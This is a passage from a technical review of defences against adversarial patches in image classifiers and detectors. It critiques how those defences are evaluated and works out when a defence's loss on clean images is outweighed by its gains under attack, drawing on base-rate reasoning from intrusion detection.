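Some developers chose their settings on the same images they used for the final results. Naseer and colleagues compared five strengths of LGS on the full ImageNet validation set, which they also used to report its accuracy. Compared with the weakest setting, the strongest lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 percentage points, but raised it by 3.2 points against patches covering 2% of the image and by 13.7 points against patches covering 4%. Chance is very unlikely to have inflated the scores, because the test used 50,000 images and only five settings, and Naseer and colleagues published the results for all five. The larger concern is that the best strength depends on the patch size, which an operator does not know in advance.

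Jing and colleagues kept PAD's settings fixed for every patch but adjusted Jedi's for some patches, because its default settings worked less well against them. This favoured Jedi, but no operator could retune a defence for each attack. Jing and colleagues do not report which settings produced Jedi's clean score. If they used different settings for clean and attacked images, the two scores are for different versions of the defence.

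Published evaluations often omit false positives on clean images. The PAD paper's main text measures how many patches each defence located, but not how much of a clean photograph it removed. Jing and colleagues argue there that a defence cannot do well by covering too much, because its detection scores would fall, but their later work showed that PAD could wrongly remove a good deal while the score barely changed. Reporting the false positive rate is not difficult, and Chen and colleagues did so throughout their tests of *Jujutsu*. In one test, with patches aimed at several different labels, the rate was 0.67% of images.

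An average can hide large losses in a few classes. Xu and colleagues report one average over the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC. A loss of 0.8 points could mean that every class lost 0.8, or that one class lost 16 and the others nothing. Similarly, the 75 images lost on ImageNet could be scattered over 1,000 classes, or could be every image in one class and half of those in another. An even spread is more likely, but a patch detector that responds to texture and colour might well perform poorly on a few highly patterned classes, and the published average does not rule this out.

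The attacked images may also be unrepresentative. To test defences against printed patches, Jing and colleagues filmed nine designs in five places and kept 1,100 photographs in which the attacks worked relatively well. This selection is sensible for comparing defences, but it overstates their benefit in daily use. Liu and colleagues report results on APRICOT, whose photographs were not selected for attack success. The patches produced the intended false detection only 7.97% of the time without a defence, and SAC lowered this to 2.17%. The gain was less than 6 percentage points because the attack usually failed even without a defence.

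Small test sets can include few difficult clean scenes. *PatchBlock* reports person detection scores on INRIA of 100% without a patch, 14.28% with one and 92.86% with the defence. These figures would fit a test on 14 images, of which the undefended object detector got 2 right and the defended one 13. A sample that small can hardly represent crowds, shop signs and foliage, the content most likely to trigger the defence's cue for detecting patches. The paper also labels the third score average precision and the other two accuracy, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

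The ImageNet results in the same paper contain an unexplained outlier. With one type of patch, the defended vision transformer scored 73.1% and 72.9% on two devices but 83.2% on a third. *PatchBlock* attributes such differences to the random choice of 1,000 images, which it says changes accuracy by about 1 point. That cannot explain a gap of 10 points, and the higher figure is only 1.4 points below the transformer's accuracy on clean images.

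Larger test sets do not solve the problem if the results are still reported as a single number. Jing and colleagues say that complicated backgrounds confuse entropy-based defences, but the PAD paper's main text gives only one clean-image score per object detector for all 288 photographs. Separate scores for photographs with simple and complicated backgrounds would have tested that explanation and shown whether such backgrounds also confuse PAD.

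## When does a region-removing defence do more good than harm?

Most tests score a defence on images that are all clean or all attacked. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system in use receives a mixture. Whether the defence helps overall depends on what proportion of the images are attacked.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of images that contain an adversarial patch. Switching the defence on loses L percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains G points on attacked ones, so overall accuracy changes by

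qG − (1 − q)L

This is positive, and the defence worth having, when

q > L / (L + G)

Suppose a defence loses 1 percentage point of accuracy on clean images and gains 49 on attacked ones. The formula gives a break-even attack rate of 1/50, or 2%. At that rate, 200 out of 10,000 images contain a patch. The defence corrects 98 of them and causes errors on 98 of the 9,800 clean images.

When G is much larger than L, the threshold is roughly L/G. G cannot exceed 100 points, so once it reaches 60 or 70, further improvement has to come mostly from reducing L.

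Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gave an early example of such a threshold, about 7.1% for a defence tested on ImageNet. Samsinger and colleagues published the formula and found thresholds of about 17% and 10% for two defences on CIFAR-10. All three defences retrain the model to resist faint changes spread over the whole image, but the same calculation applies to defences against patches.

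Choosing how strongly to defend can also help. Compared with the weakest setting of LGS, the strongest loses 1.7 points on clean images and gains 3.2 points on images with a patch covering 2% of the image. It is therefore better only if more than 35% of images contain such a patch. For patches covering 4%, the threshold is 11%.

### Traffic signs and ImageNet

The first case is *PatchCleanser* on German traffic signs, with a classifier trained on the defence's own masks. In the test by Saxena and colleagues, a normally trained ResNet-50 with no defence classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly, and the complete defended system classified 93.7% correctly, so the loss on clean signs, L, is 5.5 points. On attacked signs the scores were 76.6% and 85.7%, so the gain, G, is 9.1 points. The defence therefore reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 38% of signs (5.5/14.6) have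 a patch on them.

The second case is the same defence on ImageNet with a vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.9%, so L is 0.9. Xiang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 62.1%, so G is at least 62.1 if the undefended model fails on every attacked image. An attack rate above 0.9/63.0, or about 1.4%, is then enough for the defence to do more good than harm.

These two thresholds are not directly comparable. The 38% is based on measurements under a weak attack that was not adapted to the defence, while the 1.4% is based on a proved lower bound and assumes a perfect attack on the undefended model. The table shows the threshold for each dataset calculated both ways.

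| Comparison | L | G | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, measured attack | 5.5 | 9.1 | 38% |
| ImageNet, measured attack | 0.9 | 75.5 | 1.2% |
| Signs, proved bound | 5.5 | at least 60.0 | at most 8.4% |
| ImageNet, proved bound | 0.9 | at least 62.1 | at most 1.4% |

The measured ImageNet gain is the rise from 1.7% to 77.2% in the separate test on 1,000 images. With the proved bounds, G is nearly the same for the two datasets, but the threshold for signs is six times as high, almost entirely because the defence does more harm on clean images of signs.

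Part of that damage comes from retraining the network. Comparing the retrained network with and without the masks isolates their effect. L is then 4.2 and G is 5.0 under the measured attack, which raises the threshold to 46%. For someone deciding whether to install the system, 38% is the relevant threshold, because the alternative is an ordinary network. With normal training, the masks lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked signs, so no value of q would justify them against that attack.

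An operator can measure L on a few thousand ordinary images. G is much less certain, because a real attacker may be stronger than the one tested. Goodfellow warns that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, for both the undefended and the defended model, so a stronger attack can move the threshold either way. For LGS at its strongest setting, the threshold is about 7% based on the developers' figures. If G is only 3 points against an attacker who knows about the defence, as the later re-test roughly implies, the threshold is about 60%.

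### When errors have different costs

So far every error has counted the same. If an error under attack costs c times as much as an error on a clean image, the condition becomes

qcG > (1 − q)L

If c is large, a defence can be justified even when attacks are very rare. The table gives the smallest c that justifies the defence in each of the two worked cases.

| Images with a patch | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
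|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.4 | Below 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 145 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 14,500 |

Errors under attack can do more harm than ordinary errors because the attacker chooses them. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to fool face recognition at a secure building. The intruder needs the system to mistake them for someone with access, whereas an ordinary mistake will usually just lock out an employee, who tries again. An attacker who finds one input that works can also use it repeatedly.

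In other uses c may be close to 1. At the pedestrian crossing, missing the woman in the patterned coat is just as dangerous when the defence painted over her as when an attacker hid her. A defence against rare attacks must then cause almost no such misses on clean images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues more generally that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

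Samsinger and colleagues assume equal costs in their own analysis and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### When the clean errors fall on one class

A single value of L does not show which classes the errors fall in. The 5.5-point loss on traffic signs amounts to about 110 extra errors in 2,000 test images, 651 of which show speed limits. Saxena and colleagues do not report clean errors by class, but speed-limit signs are especially vulnerable to masks over the centre. If all 110 extra errors fell on these signs, the system would misread an additional 17% of them.

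Costs can be set class by class, which replaces L with

L* = Σ sₖ wₖ Lₖ

where sₖ is the share of clean images in class k, wₖ is the cost of an error on that class, and Lₖ is the accuracy lost on it. As an invented example, let speed limits be a third of all signs and let an error on one cost ten times as much as an error on any other sign. If the 5.5 points are spread evenly over the classes, L* is 22. If they all fall on speed limits, L* is 55. The average loss is identical, but the second system does two and a half times as much damage.

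Even on a weighted average, a defence that nobody should use can score well if the weights let prevented attacks elsewhere make up for speed-limit signs misread on clean roads. A fixed limit, such as "the defence may not cause errors on more than 1 in 1,000 clean speed-limit signs", rules out that trade-off. An operator who needs such a limit has to test each critical class separately, with enough images to measure a rate that low.

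### Why most flagged images can be clean

A patch detector with apparently low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it flags an image. As a hypothetical example, if attackers put a patch in 1 image out of 10,000, and the detector catches 95% of patches and flags 1% of clean images, then about 99% of the images it flags are clean.

Out of a million images, 100 contain a patch, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Of the 10,094 flagged images, only 0.94% were attacked. In general, with detection rate d and false positive rate f, both counted by images, the share is

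qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of patches and flags 1% of clean images. Only about 0.94% of the flagged images would contain a patch. Catching every patch would raise that share only to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. The detector could flag no more than about 1 clean image in 10,500 if half of the flagged images were to be attacked ones. With the rates that *Jujutsu* achieved on ImageNet (96.9% detection and 1.7% false positives), about 0.6% of flagged images would contain a patch at the same attack rate.

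This is the base-rate problem, and its application to security goes back to a paper by Axelsson (1999) on intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. The version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones.

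Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine. Studies he cites of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggest that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

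A region-removing defence acts without an operator, so it edits all 9,999 clean images. The harm depends on how often an edit changes the answer. Suppose it turns a right answer into a wrong one in 5% of those images and rescues 80% of the attacked images it flags. It causes about 500 errors and prevents 76. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence does more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile if an error under attack is more than about 6.6 times as harmful as an error on a clean image. If anyone needs the footage later, the edits to the other 9,499 clean images also do harm, which L does not include.

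A defence can therefore be worth using even when most of its flags are false. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) works through a case where ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The attack rate came from a simulated Air Force network, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. The detector's best setting caught 72% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 0.015% of normal sessions. At those rates, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false, yet responding to every alarm was still the cheapest policy. It stopped being worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 session in 15 million was an intrusion. When more than 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, the cheapest policy was to treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

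### How common are patch attacks?

All of this needs a value for q, but a limited search of research papers found no published estimate of how often people use adversarial patches against working systems. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patch attacks, cites demonstrations in academic settings and on real autonomous vehicles, but these don't show how often attacks happen. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the share of inputs an attacker can influence may be "as low as one percent". They offer no data for this, and 1% seems high for a camera in a public place. If one person wearing a patch is in view for nine seconds a day, the patch appears in about 1 frame in 10,000.

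An operator cannot easily work out q from the defence's own flags. In the invented example, the detector flags 1.0094% of images, and it would flag 1.0000% if nobody were attacking. To tell these apart, the operator would need to know the false positive rate on that street to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone could check the flagged images instead, but harmless objects complicate this too. *Minority Reports Defense* notes that stickers on road signs are not uncommon, and that people read the signs without trouble and may leave the stickers in place.

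Developers often train or test with a much higher proportion of attacks than these figures suggest. Xu and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of attacked and clean images for *PatchZero*. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) shows that assuming too many attacks can lower accuracy on clean images, although it studied a different kind of defence, which monitors series of queries to a classifier. The researchers had assumed that half of all queries were part of an attack. When they removed the attacks without retraining the defence, accuracy on clean images fell by between 0.4 and 1.1 points. They say that the attack rate depends on the environment and suggest retraining when it changes. A loss of that size would matter here, since L is only 0.9 in the ImageNet case.

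The attack rate may also depend on the defence. Goodfellow notes that attackers may target more vulnerable models more often. In the model by Samsinger and colleagues, an attack pays when its success rate exceeds

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failing) / (reward for success + penalty for failing)

They argue that this value is close to zero because attempts are cheap and failures usually go unpunished, so a rational attacker attacks every image within reach. A defence that pushed the success rate below this value would deter all attacks, and the break-even formula would then understate its benefit. For traffic signs, complete deterrence would lower the threshold from 38% to 24%. But the defended system still misread 14% of attacked signs, so it would deter only attackers who don't think a 14% chance of success is worth the attempt.
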